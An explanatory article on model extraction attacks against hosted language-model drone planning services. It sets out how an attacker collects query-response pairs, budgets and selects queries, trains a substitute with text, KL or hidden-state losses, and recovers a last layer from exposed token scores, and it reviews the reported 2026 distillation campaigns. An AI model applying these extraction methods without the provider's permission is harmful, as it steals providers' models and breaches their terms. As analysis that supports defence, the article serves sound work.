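# Model extraction attacks on language-model planning services for drones

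## Hosted language-model planners for drones and the idea of distillation

A language-model planning service for drones is a hosted language model that turns an instruction and a description of the situation into a plan, code or actions for a drone. The operator uses the model over the internet and never holds a copy of it. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour through its query interface without the provider's permission. The attacker sends many inputs to the model under attack (the target planner), records the outputs, and trains a second model (the substitute model) on the resulting input-output pairs. Extraction predates today's chatbots, and early studies mostly copied image classifiers, according to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying language models that grade answers.

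Commercial planning services for drones exist but are new. One is FlightHub 2 Copilot, an assistant in drone maker DJI's cloud platform. According to gnss.ae's *AI Drone Operations with DJI FlightHub 2 Copilot*, an operator types or speaks a request, and Copilot finds the location, works out a route and altitude, and shows a mission plan that the operator must approve before takeoff. The US defence company Scout AI (2026) has announced Fury, a military counterpart that drafts a plan for a mixed group of air and ground vehicles and waits for a commander's approval.

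Few drone teams have deployed language models. *When Large Language Models Meet UAV Projects* (Chen, Que and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 52 drone developers in 15 countries. About 40% (21 respondents) had tried to use a language model in a drone project. The share of teams with a deployed system was 19.05%, which is consistent with four of those 21. Most respondents (82.7%) preferred a hybrid mode with onboard assistance to direct control by the model.

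### From the operator's words to flight

Suppose a farm operator subscribes to a hypothetical planning service with ten drone functions: `takeoff`, `land`, `fly_to`, `return_home`, `hover`, `set_speed`, `get_position`, `get_battery`, `start_video` and `stop_video`. The operator types, "Survey the edge of the field at 20 m, avoid the no-fly zone and return at 30% battery."

The model needs more than that sentence. It also needs the list of functions, and it needs the drone's state. Here the field measures 200 m by 100 m, the drone stands at the south-west corner, its battery is at 90%, and a no-fly zone covers the north-east corner, from 160 to 200 m east and from 70 to 100 m north. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GSCE*, built prompts for drone control from four parts: guidelines on the model's role and coding style, documentation of the available functions, constraints such as which direction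 counts as "left" for the drone, and a few worked examples that pair a task with correct code. The invented service assembles something similar and returns this plan:

```
takeoff(20)
start_video()
for x, y in [(200,0), (200,60), (150,60), (150,100), (0,100), (0,0)]:
    if get_battery() <= 30:
        break
    fly_to(x, y, 20)
stop_video()
return_home()
```

The drone follows the edge of the field, flies around the forbidden corner with a margin of 10 m and finishes where it began. A weakness of the plan is that the drone checks its battery only at the corners, so the charge could drop below 30% halfway along a 200 m side and the drone would still fly on to the next corner before turning back.

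The plan then goes to a plan checker, which is software outside the model that rejects plans breaking fixed rules, such as altitude limits or no-fly zones. It can use geometry to confirm that every point lies at 20 m and that no line between two points crosses the forbidden rectangle. A checker that tests only geometry would miss the battery problem, which depends on wind and the state of the cells. Wang and colleagues cite systems that send the problems a checker finds back to the model as a new prompt, while Copilot has a person decide at this stage.

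An approved plan still has to reach the flight controller, the onboard computer that stabilises the aircraft and drives its motors. Ramos-Silva and Burke (2026) built this link for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several open models in *A Universal Large Language Model*. Their server gives the model 45 tools, such as taking off or flying to a position, and translates each call into MAVLink, the message protocol of the widely used open-source flight software ArduPilot and PX4. In a cage about 3 m on each side, a real drone weighing under 250 g took off when the model's virtual coin came up heads, and landed after the model had answered a question about films. The longer missions ran in simulation.

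In those simulated flights, the model treated a movement as complete once it had sent the command. Asked to take off, fly somewhere and land, it sent all the commands together, and the drone landed before it reached the target. In another run, the drone set off before it had finished climbing and hit an obstacle. Ramos-Silva and Burke added tools that wait for a movement to finish, and moved some of the monitoring into the server. The field plan above works only if `fly_to` delays the next line until the drone has arrived, and the service's software, not the model, provides that delay.

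Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of security research on robots that run on large pretrained models, describe this division of labour as three functions. A planning module turns the instruction *u* and the observations *o* into a plan, *p* = G(*u*, *o*). A policy module turns the observations and the plan into an action, *a* = Π(*o*, *p*). A control module turns the action and the robot's physical state *x* into motion commands, *c* = K(*a*, *x*). The language model usually serves only as G, so someone who copies it still has to get Π, K and any plan checker elsewhere.

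### Three forms of output

The field plan is free code, meaning ordinary Python that may contain loops, conditions and arithmetic. Wang and colleagues used two versions of GPT-4 to write such code for 44 tasks and ran it in AirSim, a flight simulator. The tasks ranged from "Fly 5 meters down, then fly 4 meters up" to diagonal movements measured from the drone's own axes. Free code can express almost any mission, but it can also call a function that does not exist or loop forever. Wang and colleagues forbade both in the prompt. They repeated the constraints in the worked examples because, they report, a model can fail to follow written constraints while generating code.

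A restricted drone language moves such prohibitions out of the prompt and into the grammar. The early example is MiniSpec, which Chen, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *TypeFly*, designed for GPT-4 to write and for a small indoor drone to carry out. A MiniSpec program can call only the skills on a fixed list. Every loop has a fixed number of rounds, so every loop ends. This line turns the drone through a full circle in search of an object:

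```
8{?iv($1)==True{->True}tc(45)}->False
```

The program checks up to eight times whether the object is in view. If it is, the program stops and reports success. Otherwise, the drone turns 45 degrees clockwise. If the object isn't found after eight tries, the program reports failure. This one-line program takes 18 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, compared with 41 for the same routine in Python.

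Chen and colleagues approximated GPT-4's response time as *a*·*N*in + *b*·*N*out + *c*, where the two *N*s count the tokens in the prompt and in the answer, and *c* covers the network and the queue. In March 2024 they measured *b* at roughly 2,800 times *a*, so lengthening the answer added far more delay than lengthening the prompt. MiniSpec shortened the answer, and TypeFly also started executing the first statement while GPT-4 was still generating the rest. Together these changes cut response time by up to 62%. A single TypeFly mission can produce several exchanges with the hosted model, because during flight the skill `probe` can send it a short question about the current scene, and the keyword `replan` can discard the rest of a plan and request a new one.

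Tool calls like those Ramos-Silva and Burke used belong to the same family, since the model picks a tool from a fixed list and fills in the values. Fury's output also belongs to it, as Scout AI describes that output as structured instructions in the format of each vehicle's interface.

In the third form, a vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction and returns a movement, with no written plan. The drone moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (Sa, Park and colleagues, 2026) names CognitiveDrone as a system that generates flight commands in this way. Many current models return a short run of future actions for each image, which spreads a slow model's computing time over several control steps and makes the motion smoother.

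What an attacker can copy from one exchange depends on the form of the output. The invented service returns a whole mission, with its route, safety margin and battery rule. One exchange with a vision-language-action model yields only a fraction of a second to a few seconds of flight, which means little without the exchanges before and after it. The useful unit for such a model is the trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from one mission, where each action affects the next observation.

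### What the interface reveals and hides

A customer of a planning service sees the plan or the code, since the drone has to fly it, though some services show less. Copilot's operator sees a mission summary with the destination, altitude and intended actions, and gnss.ae mentions no program code. Customers can also learn which requests a service accepts, from the manual or by trying them, but public descriptions are not always reliable on this point. According to gnss.ae, Copilot cannot launch stored waypoint missions, but *DJI FlightHub 2*, by the drone retailer heliguy, gives starting a scheduled survey route as a sample command.

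Large providers now tend to withhold reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, users normally see final responses, summaries of the reasoning and interactions with tools. Drone planners can also reveal reasoning in the code they produce. The worked examples of Wang and colleagues include comments that explain each step, and the model imitates them. TypeFly, by contrast, requests only the program, to save time. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, the numerical weights the model gave to each word fragment it might have written next.

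The provider keeps the weights and training data on its own machines. It normally also hides the system prompt, the text it places before every customer's request, which in a finished product may contain the function list, constraints and worked examples. A customer who calls a general model directly and writes the prompt himself, as the research teams did, already has those details. The plan checker is usually hidden too, although a customer who sees plans rejected can guess some of its rules.

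Hosting a model hides it only partly. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, cites work in which simple text queries recovered system prompts, some from services in commercial use. It also cites LLMmap, a tool that distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after eight interactions, even when the system prompt was unknown. If these results carry over to drone products, a customer could probably identify the general model behind a planning service and perhaps read the instructions that adapt it to drones, but would not obtain the model's weights this way.

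### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It requires many examples of the teacher's outputs but no access to its inner workings. In the farm case, the teacher would write plans for thousands of fields with varying shapes, no-fly zones and battery levels. Training would then adjust the student until its plans resembled the teacher's. The student's plans would very likely also read the battery only at corners, as the teacher's do.

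Distillation grew out of model compression. In *Model Compression* (2006), Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil had a large ensemble of models label fresh data, then trained a single small neural network on those labels. The small network came close to the ensemble's accuracy and ran far faster. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the method its present name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They stressed the value of training the student on the teacher's probabilities rather than only its answers. If a planner gives 55% to `fly_to` and 40% to `hover`, the student can learn from these probabilities that hovering was nearly as good a choice, whereas the finished plan shows only `fly_to`.

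*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes extraction from traditional distillation by access, with extraction using only inputs and outputs and distillation needing the teacher's parameters. This distinction seems too strict, because the 2006 method used only the ensemble's predictions, and OpenAI describes distillation as one model learning from data that another produced. The training can be identical in both cases, and distillation becomes extraction when it is done without permission.

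Drone operators have ordinary reasons to want a small student model that runs on the aircraft. A hosted planner needs a working link, which a drone may lose at the far end of a field or behind a building. A drone with its survey plan already on board could still finish its route, but it could not request a new plan if a crane blocked the way. If a vision-language-action model in the cloud controlled the drone, losing the link would cut off its next movement command.

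Delay is the other common reason for moving a planner onto the drone, but it is a weaker reason than it seems. In the TypeFly measurements, the network accounted for only tens of milliseconds, while GPT-4's computation took at least ten times as long, even for an answer of five tokens. Moving the planner therefore saves time mainly if the new model runs quickly on the drone's hardware, which Ramos-Silva and Burke point out is limited by weight and energy on drones of every size. Distillation is appealing because it uses the plans of a model too large for that hardware to train one small enough to run on it.

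### The evidence so far

No published extraction of a commercial drone planning service is known as of autumn 2026. Gong and colleagues analysed 96 of 290 candidate papers on the security and privacy of robots with large pretrained models, and last updated their review in June 2026. Their table of attacks on the model itself includes hidden backdoors, jailbreaks, misleading images and tests of whether a given recording was in the training data, but no extraction of a planner. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since a provider may not notice that its planner has been copied and has little reason to announce it.

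Experiments on program code provide closer evidence. *JudgeStealer* cites a study by Li and colleagues, who extracted specialised coding abilities from hosted models. In such experiments, researchers can measure how good a copy is by giving it and the hosted model the same tasks. How far the results apply to real operations is uncertain. Most research on language models for drones concerns small aircraft and isolated parts of the task, according to *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025). The systems above fit that description, since TypeFly flew in an office, GSCE in a simulator, and Ramos-Silva and Burke's real drone in a cage.

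Reports of campaigns against general language-model services describe extraction at a much larger scale. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began in early July 2026 and targeted its models' hidden reasoning. Both accounts come from interested parties, and neither campaign targeted a drone service. They are relevant to drones because planners can run on these same general models, as Ramos-Silva and Burke's did. One can only infer whether the methods would work as well against a specialised planner with fewer customers and a narrower range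 of normal requests.

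## How an attacker collects queries and responses

An attacker who wants to copy a planning service can start as an ordinary customer, who sends inputs and reads outputs without access to the weights. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* treats the service as a function *M* that turns an input *x* into an output *M*(*x*). One input together with the output it produced is a query-response pair, and *N* queries yield this dataset:

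*D* = {(*x*ᵢ, *M*(*x*ᵢ))}, for *i* = 1, …, *N*, with *N* ≤ *B*

The limit *B* is the query budget, meaning the number of queries the attacker can afford or can send before the provider steps in.

In the farm example, *x* contains the operator's sentence and the facts the service accepts about the situation, such as the field's size, the no-fly zone and the battery charge. *M* is the whole service, including the hidden prompt and possibly the plan checker. If the provider runs the checker before returning a plan, the attacker records only plans that passed. A substitute trained on these plans may learn to avoid no-fly zones, but the attacker would need another checker to catch the substitute's mistakes.

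### Task accuracy and fidelity

Some attackers want a planner that works, and others want one that behaves like the target. Matthew Jagielski and colleagues separated these aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2020), which dealt with image classifiers. For a planner, task accuracy is how often the substitute completes the mission correctly. Fidelity is how often the substitute gives the same answer as the target planner, including its mistakes. If *S* is the substitute and *x* a mission drawn from a test set, then:

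task accuracy = Pr[*S*(*x*) completes the mission]

fidelity = Pr[*S*(*x*) = *M*(*x*)]

Jagielski and colleagues connected accuracy with theft, because a thief wants a usable product, and fidelity with reconnaissance, in which the attacker studies the copy to find weaknesses in the original.

The field plan from the previous section shows how task accuracy and fidelity can differ. Its drone reads the battery only at the corners. Suppose this causes ten missions in 100 to fail. A substitute that reproduces this behavior completes 90 missions and fails on the same ten. Another substitute has the drone read the battery every 20 m and completes all 100, so it has higher task accuracy and lower fidelity. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee high fidelity either. Two planners that each complete 90 missions could fail on entirely different ones, and their results would then agree in only 80.

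Measuring fidelity is harder for plans than for image labels, because two plans can differ in text and still produce the same route. A tester could compare the code, the sequence of function calls, the path flown or the outcome. The substitute with the frequent battery readings matches the target's code in none of the 100 missions but matches the outcome in 90.

Language models also vary their answers to the same input. For example, a target might send the drone anticlockwise around a field in 70% of runs and clockwise in the rest. Two runs of the target would agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A substitute that always flies anticlockwise would agree with the target 70% of the time, and no substitute could do better on that field. A fidelity score of 70% is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also measures how often two runs of the target agree.

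### From missions to usable pairs

The attacker first chooses which missions to ask about. The survey distinguishes general extraction, which spreads queries over a broad range of subjects, from targeted extraction, which concentrates on one capability. Copying a drone planner is normally targeted extraction. For a farm planner, the attacker would list the jobs that farm operators request, such as surveying a boundary, filming a damaged fence or checking a water trough.

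The attacker then turns each job into a template with variable parts. For the field survey, these are the dimensions of the field, the position of the no-fly zone, the altitude, the battery level at which the drone returns and the wording of the request. The drone's reported state has to vary too. If every query reported a battery at 90%, the dataset would contain no examples of how the target plans for a drone at 35%, and the substitute would have to extrapolate.

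A useful record includes the complete input, because the same sentence should lead to different plans at 90% and 35% battery. It also includes the date and, if the service provides it, the model version, because providers replace their models and pairs collected before and after a change come from two different planners. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published by Claude's developer Anthropic, accuses three Chinese companies of extraction and describes one such change. When Anthropic released a new model during the alleged campaign by MiniMax, MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

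Some responses are useless for training. They may stop in the middle of a line, call a function that doesn't exist or duplicate an earlier pair. What else to discard depends on the attacker's aim. An attacker who wants task accuracy can run each plan in a simulator and drop those that fail, which would remove many of the plans with the battery problem and might make the substitute better than the target. An attacker who wants fidelity has to keep the failures and refusals, because they are part of the behaviour to be copied.

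### Random, task-specific and adaptive queries

Random queries take the least effort to write, and they have worked surprisingly well on older language services. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues copied services built on BERT, Google's 2018 language model. They sent random sequences of words, arranged by a few simple rules for each task. They spent a few hundred dollars on queries and obtained copies that performed only slightly worse than the originals.

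This result probably doesn't carry over to planners. A classifier has to label any input, even nonsense, and the attacker learns something from the label. A planner that receives random words can return a clarifying question or no plan. Random numbers within a sensible request are more promising, since "survey the edge at 37 m" is still a request for a route.

Task-specific queries resemble the missions that real operators fly, so most of them cover situations the substitute will encounter. However, they include few rare cases. If one mission in 1,000 launches from inside a no-fly zone, 20,000 realistic queries will contain only about 20 such missions, which may be too few for the substitute to learn how the target handles them.

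With adaptive selection, the attacker uses earlier answers to choose the next query. Suppose the target refuses to start the survey below some battery level between 30% and 94%. Testing every whole percentage could take more than 60 queries. Halving the range each time finds the level in about six, provided the target applies one consistent threshold. For behaviour with no single threshold, the attacker can train two rough substitute models and query the target on missions where their plans differ. Both approaches save queries but take time, because each round depends on the answers from the previous one.

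According to the survey, early extraction techniques needed millions of queries, while newer ones select the inputs that reveal most about the model. Several of the studies it cites on this point tested attacks on BERT-based services, which return a label or a short answer. The reduction in queries that adaptive selection would bring against a drone planner can only be inferred, because plans are longer and can differ in many more ways.

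### Single plans and whole trajectories

When a service returns the whole mission at once, the attacker doesn't need a drone. They can submit imaginary fields and receive plans without flying them. The queries are also independent of one another, so the attacker can send them in any order.

To copy a service that steers the drone step by step, an attacker has to collect trajectories. A trajectory of *T* steps has the form (*o*₁, *a*₁, *o*₂, *a*₂, …, *o*_T, *a*_T), where *o* is an observation and *a* is the action the target returned in response. Since each observation depends on the previous action, the attacker needs a simulator or a real aircraft, and the simulator's images have to resemble what a camera would record. Systems such as TypeFly fall between step-by-step control and one-time planning, since they return a program but can query the hosted model again during the flight.

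Unlike single plans, trajectories also show only what the target does in the places it reaches. If the substitute drifts 2 m off that path, its camera may record a scene unlike any in the dataset, and its next action is more likely to be wrong.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell examined this problem for imitation learning in general in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). If a learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would reach, its total loss over *T* steps can exceed the expert's by up to ε*T*². With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that equals ten bad steps, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound. In their remedy, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in the situations that arise, and those answers are added to the training data. The extra loss then grows roughly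 in proportion to ε*T*, as long as errors are easy to correct. Ross and other colleagues later used DAgger to train a small drone to dodge trees, with a human pilot as the expert.

In an extraction, the target planner would take the pilot's place. The attacker would have to keep querying it while the substitute flew, and so would need access to the service after the first round of training. If the provider cut off access after that round, the attacker would have only the target's own paths to train on.

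### Coverage and cost of the field survey

The invented farm service has ten drone functions, so a five-call plan has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences, without counting different altitudes or positions. Most of these sequences, such as five landings in a row, are useless. If a plan must begin with `takeoff` and end with `land` or `return_home`, and none of these three may appear in the middle, the count drops to 7³ × 2 = 686.

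Parameters increase the count further. On a grid with points every 10 m, the 200 m by 100 m field has 21 × 11 = 231 positions. With five altitudes, `fly_to` has 1,155 possible destinations, so there are about 1.5 billion possible sequences of three flights. The plan in the previous section has 16 calls if the battery lasts. The attacker couldn't try every sequence even if there were fewer, because a customer chooses the situation and the target planner chooses the calls.

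It makes more sense to count situations. Here is a modest grid for the field survey alone:

| What varies | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Dimensions of the field | 10 |
| Position of the no-fly zone | 10 |
| Altitude | 5 |
| Battery charge at the start | 5 |
| Battery level for the return | 4 |
| Wording of the request | 2 |
| All combinations | 20,000 |

These 20,000 queries cover one kind of mission, with a single no-fly zone and no wind. Adding two conditions with five values each would raise the number to 500,000. An attacker limited to 20,000 queries would therefore sample realistic missions and draw new values for each query. The sample leaves out most combinations, but it can include thousands of field sizes instead of ten, as well as fences and water troughs.

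Collecting queries and responses costs little. As an illustration, a query might have 1,500 input tokens for the request, the function list and the drone's state, and 500 output tokens for the plan. The service might charge $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, though these are not the prices of any drone product.

- Input: 20,000 × 1,500 = 30 million tokens, or $120
- Output: 20,000 × 500 = 10 million tokens, or $200
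- Total: $320, or 1.6 cents per query

If a fifth of the responses are unusable, each usable pair costs 2 cents. If the service also bills 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning per answer at the output price, this adds $800, bringing the total to $1,120. These figures exclude the cost of the simulator, the training and the labour of designing missions.

Trajectories cost more. A mission with 40 exchanges, each with 1,500 input tokens and 50 output tokens, would cost 28 cents at the same prices, so the $320 would buy about 1,140 missions. At ten minutes each, a real drone would take 190 hours to fly them, which is a strong reason to use a simulator.

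The number of requests would probably limit the attacker sooner than their price. A farm that plans ten flights a day would take about five and a half years to send 20,000 requests. An account that sent them in a week would look nothing like a farm, especially at a specialised service with few customers. The query budget depends heavily on how closely the provider monitors accounts.

### The 2026 campaigns against general services

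The reported campaigns against general language-model services remain allegations. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of breaching its terms of service by generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

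The alleged targets in February were coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (working through a task in several steps). Tool use is the closest of these to drone planning, because Ramos-Silva and Burke's models flew drones by calling tools. The February account contains no mention of drones, so the connection is an inference from the kind of output.

Anthropic's next public allegation came in June, against Alibaba. As Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports, the company counted 28.8 million exchanges from more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September threat report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives higher figures and names more companies. The daily averages in this table are simple divisions of its totals:

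| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | about 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | about 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | about 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | about 20,000 |

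The whole budget in the farm example equals one average day of the smallest campaign in the table. The comparison is limited because these companies allegedly wanted skills for general-purpose models, while the farm attacker wants one narrow skill. Anthropic also reports that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it does not say how many fewer.

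The totals overstate how many examples the companies gathered for imitation, because some exchanges served other purposes. During one ten-day period in June, most of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu served to clean up material that Zhipu had already collected. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to judge the quality of answers, among other things. The June and September figures for Alibaba also cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

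In the September report, Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed requests from their own customers to Claude and kept at least some of the answers for training. An attacker who does this gets realistic queries without having to invent them. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought recorded exchanges from data vendors, so it would have obtained query-response pairs without sending the queries itself. For drones, the equivalent source would be a company that resells a planning service and stores its customers' missions, though no report describes a company doing so.

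Anthropic says the operators disguised their traffic as ordinary use by many unrelated customers. It still attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence", based on technical records and, in some of the February cases, confirmation from industry partners. Outsiders have Anthropic's counts and conclusions but not the logs they are based on.

Other providers have described smaller episodes. Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The operation that OpenAI disclosed in September peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI gave no success rate and was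 unsure whether all the operators belonged together. OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence.

There is even less evidence for a more recent claim that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, to train their latest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) attributes the claim to anonymous sources quoted by The Information, a technology news outlet. Those sources said that Anthropic's tighter safeguards had pushed the companies towards OpenAI. Nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data confirming the claim.

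The US government backed the allegations on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They say the activity dates back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They recommend that US companies improve detection, alter responses to suspected distillers and share intelligence. The skills DeepSeek allegedly extracted include "agentic functions" and "API rule-driven tasks", which both resemble a drone planner's work.

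The advisory says DeepSeek extracted data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, so either the period or the list must be wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has published for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists unreliable evidence of who copied which models.

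### Replies from China and from the companies

China rejected the advisory the next day. According to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that US companies extensively distil Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms. Much of the reply concerns whether distillation is legitimate. The ministry did not address any individual figure or account, so its reply leaves open how much of the alleged traffic took place.

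AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions about the advisory. Alibaba also gave no immediate answer about the September threat report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation.

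After the June allegation, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's AI industry research institute. He called distillation a widely adopted technique and saw the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's progress. Less than three months later, Anthropic also named SenseTime in its threat report.

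Criticism has also come from outside China. Computer Weekly points out that the US developers face accusations of training on other people's work without permission, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed materially from their own use of others' intellectual property. None had replied by publication.

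## How a substitute is trained on the collected plans

An attacker with a set of query-response pairs usually starts from an existing model, such as an open-weight model that anyone can download and that can already read English and write Python. Training on the pairs then makes the model's plans more like the target planner's. A loss function measures the remaining difference as a single number, and the training software adjusts the model's weights in small steps to lower that number.

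### Three losses and the access they need

If the service returns only text, the loss for one pair is:

*L*text = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the full input, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the target's plan, and *p* is the probability the substitute assigns to that token given the input and the tokens before it. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling closed models, calls this the dominant approach for teachers that return only text. The sum covers only the response, not the prompt, so the substitute learns to write plans and not to imitate requests.

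The line `if get_battery() <= 30:` from the field plan illustrates how the loss works. The probabilities are invented, and real models may split the line into different tokens.

| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Probability after training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| `get_battery` | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| `()` | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
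| `<=` | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `30` | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| `:` | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Whole line | 0.02 | 3.80 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The loss drops most on `30`, which the substitute should ideally learn to copy from the operator's request. But if every request in the dataset named 30%, a substitute that always wrote 30 would reach the same low loss, and it would still write 30 when an operator asked for 40%.

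The loss also doesn't depend on how an error would affect the flight. If the substitute is evenly split between `60` and `80` for the second corner of the route, the loss is 0.69. It would be the same if the substitute were evenly split between two names for a variable, even though a drone sent to (200, 80) would enter the no-fly zone.

A service that exposes token probabilities allows a more informative loss. The model first computes a raw score *z*, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ above 1 flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens count for more. With *s*_T and *s*_S as the softened probabilities of teacher and student, the loss at each position is:

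*L*KL = τ² Σᵥ *s*_T(*v*) log[*s*_T(*v*) / *s*_S(*v*)]

The sum over all tokens *v* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The factor τ² offsets the weaker training signal that softening causes. Suppose the target assigns 55% to `fly_to`, 40% to `hover` and 5% to `land`. At τ = 2 these become 46%, 40% and 14%. A substitute that assigns 90%, 5% and 5% has a text loss of only 0.11 when the target's output is `fly_to`. Its KL divergence at τ = 1 is 0.56, because it assigns 5% to `hover` where the target assigns 40%.

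The text of the plans shows the same preferences, but only over many queries. An attacker could send one request 100 times and count about 55 plans with `fly_to` at this point and 40 with `hover`. With the KL loss, the attacker gets this information from a single query, though the loss in its usual form requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary.

A third loss compares the models' hidden states, the vectors they compute between input and output. A common form is Σₜ ‖*h*_T,t − *A* *h*_S,t‖², where the matrix *A* converts the student's vectors to the length of the teacher's. Computing *h*_T requires running the teacher on one's own machine, which requires its weights. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists hidden states, weights and token probabilities as unavailable from a teacher that returns only text. This loss is useful to a company that shrinks its own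 planner, but an outsider who already had the weights could copy them instead of training a substitute.

### Recovering parameters from exposed probabilities

Exposed scores can also reveal part of the weights. A language model's last layer multiplies a hidden vector of *d* numbers by a matrix to produce the score of every token. The vocabulary is much larger than *d*, so the scores can vary in only *d* independent directions, and an attacker who collects enough of them can recover the matrix up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with commercial models. They knew of no production service that returned every score, but some returned the highest few and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. The team used this control to move other tokens into the highest few and work out their scores.

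Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues (2025), in *Clone What You Can't Steal*, recovered a model's last layer with fewer than 10,000 queries and trained the student's remaining layers with the KL loss. The six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was only 7.3% above the teacher's. However, the teacher, distilGPT-2, which has six layers and about 81 million parameters, predicted the test text very poorly. Its perplexity was 1,826, as if it were guessing among 1,826 equally likely tokens. The method also assumes a service that returns at least *d* + 1 unrounded scores per query. A planner's last layer would be of little use by itself, since the computation that produces the plan happens in the earlier layers.

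### What reasoning traces add

If the attacker also has a reasoning trace *r*, the substitute can learn to write the trace first and then the plan:

*L* = −log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Each term is again a sum over tokens. For the farm field, a trace might read, "The zone starts at 70 m north. Keep 10 m away, so turn at 60 m." The plan contains only the last of these numbers, 60. A substitute trained only on plans would have to infer the 10 m rule by comparing many fields, and it might learn a different rule that fits the same examples.

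In *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much the text a teacher writes before its actions helps in training web agents, which are models that operate a browser. The teacher, GPT-5.5, wrote its thoughts, a running plan, the current step number and a memory note before each action. A student with 4 billion parameters completed 9.7% of tasks after training on the actions alone and 29.8% after training on the full responses. Two other students gained 10 and 13 percentage points.

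Reasoning probably accounts for only part of this gain. The software showed the student the current page and the student's earlier responses, so a student trained to write only clicks had no notes about previous pages. The explanations were also part of the requested output, unlike the reasoning traces that large providers now tend to withhold.

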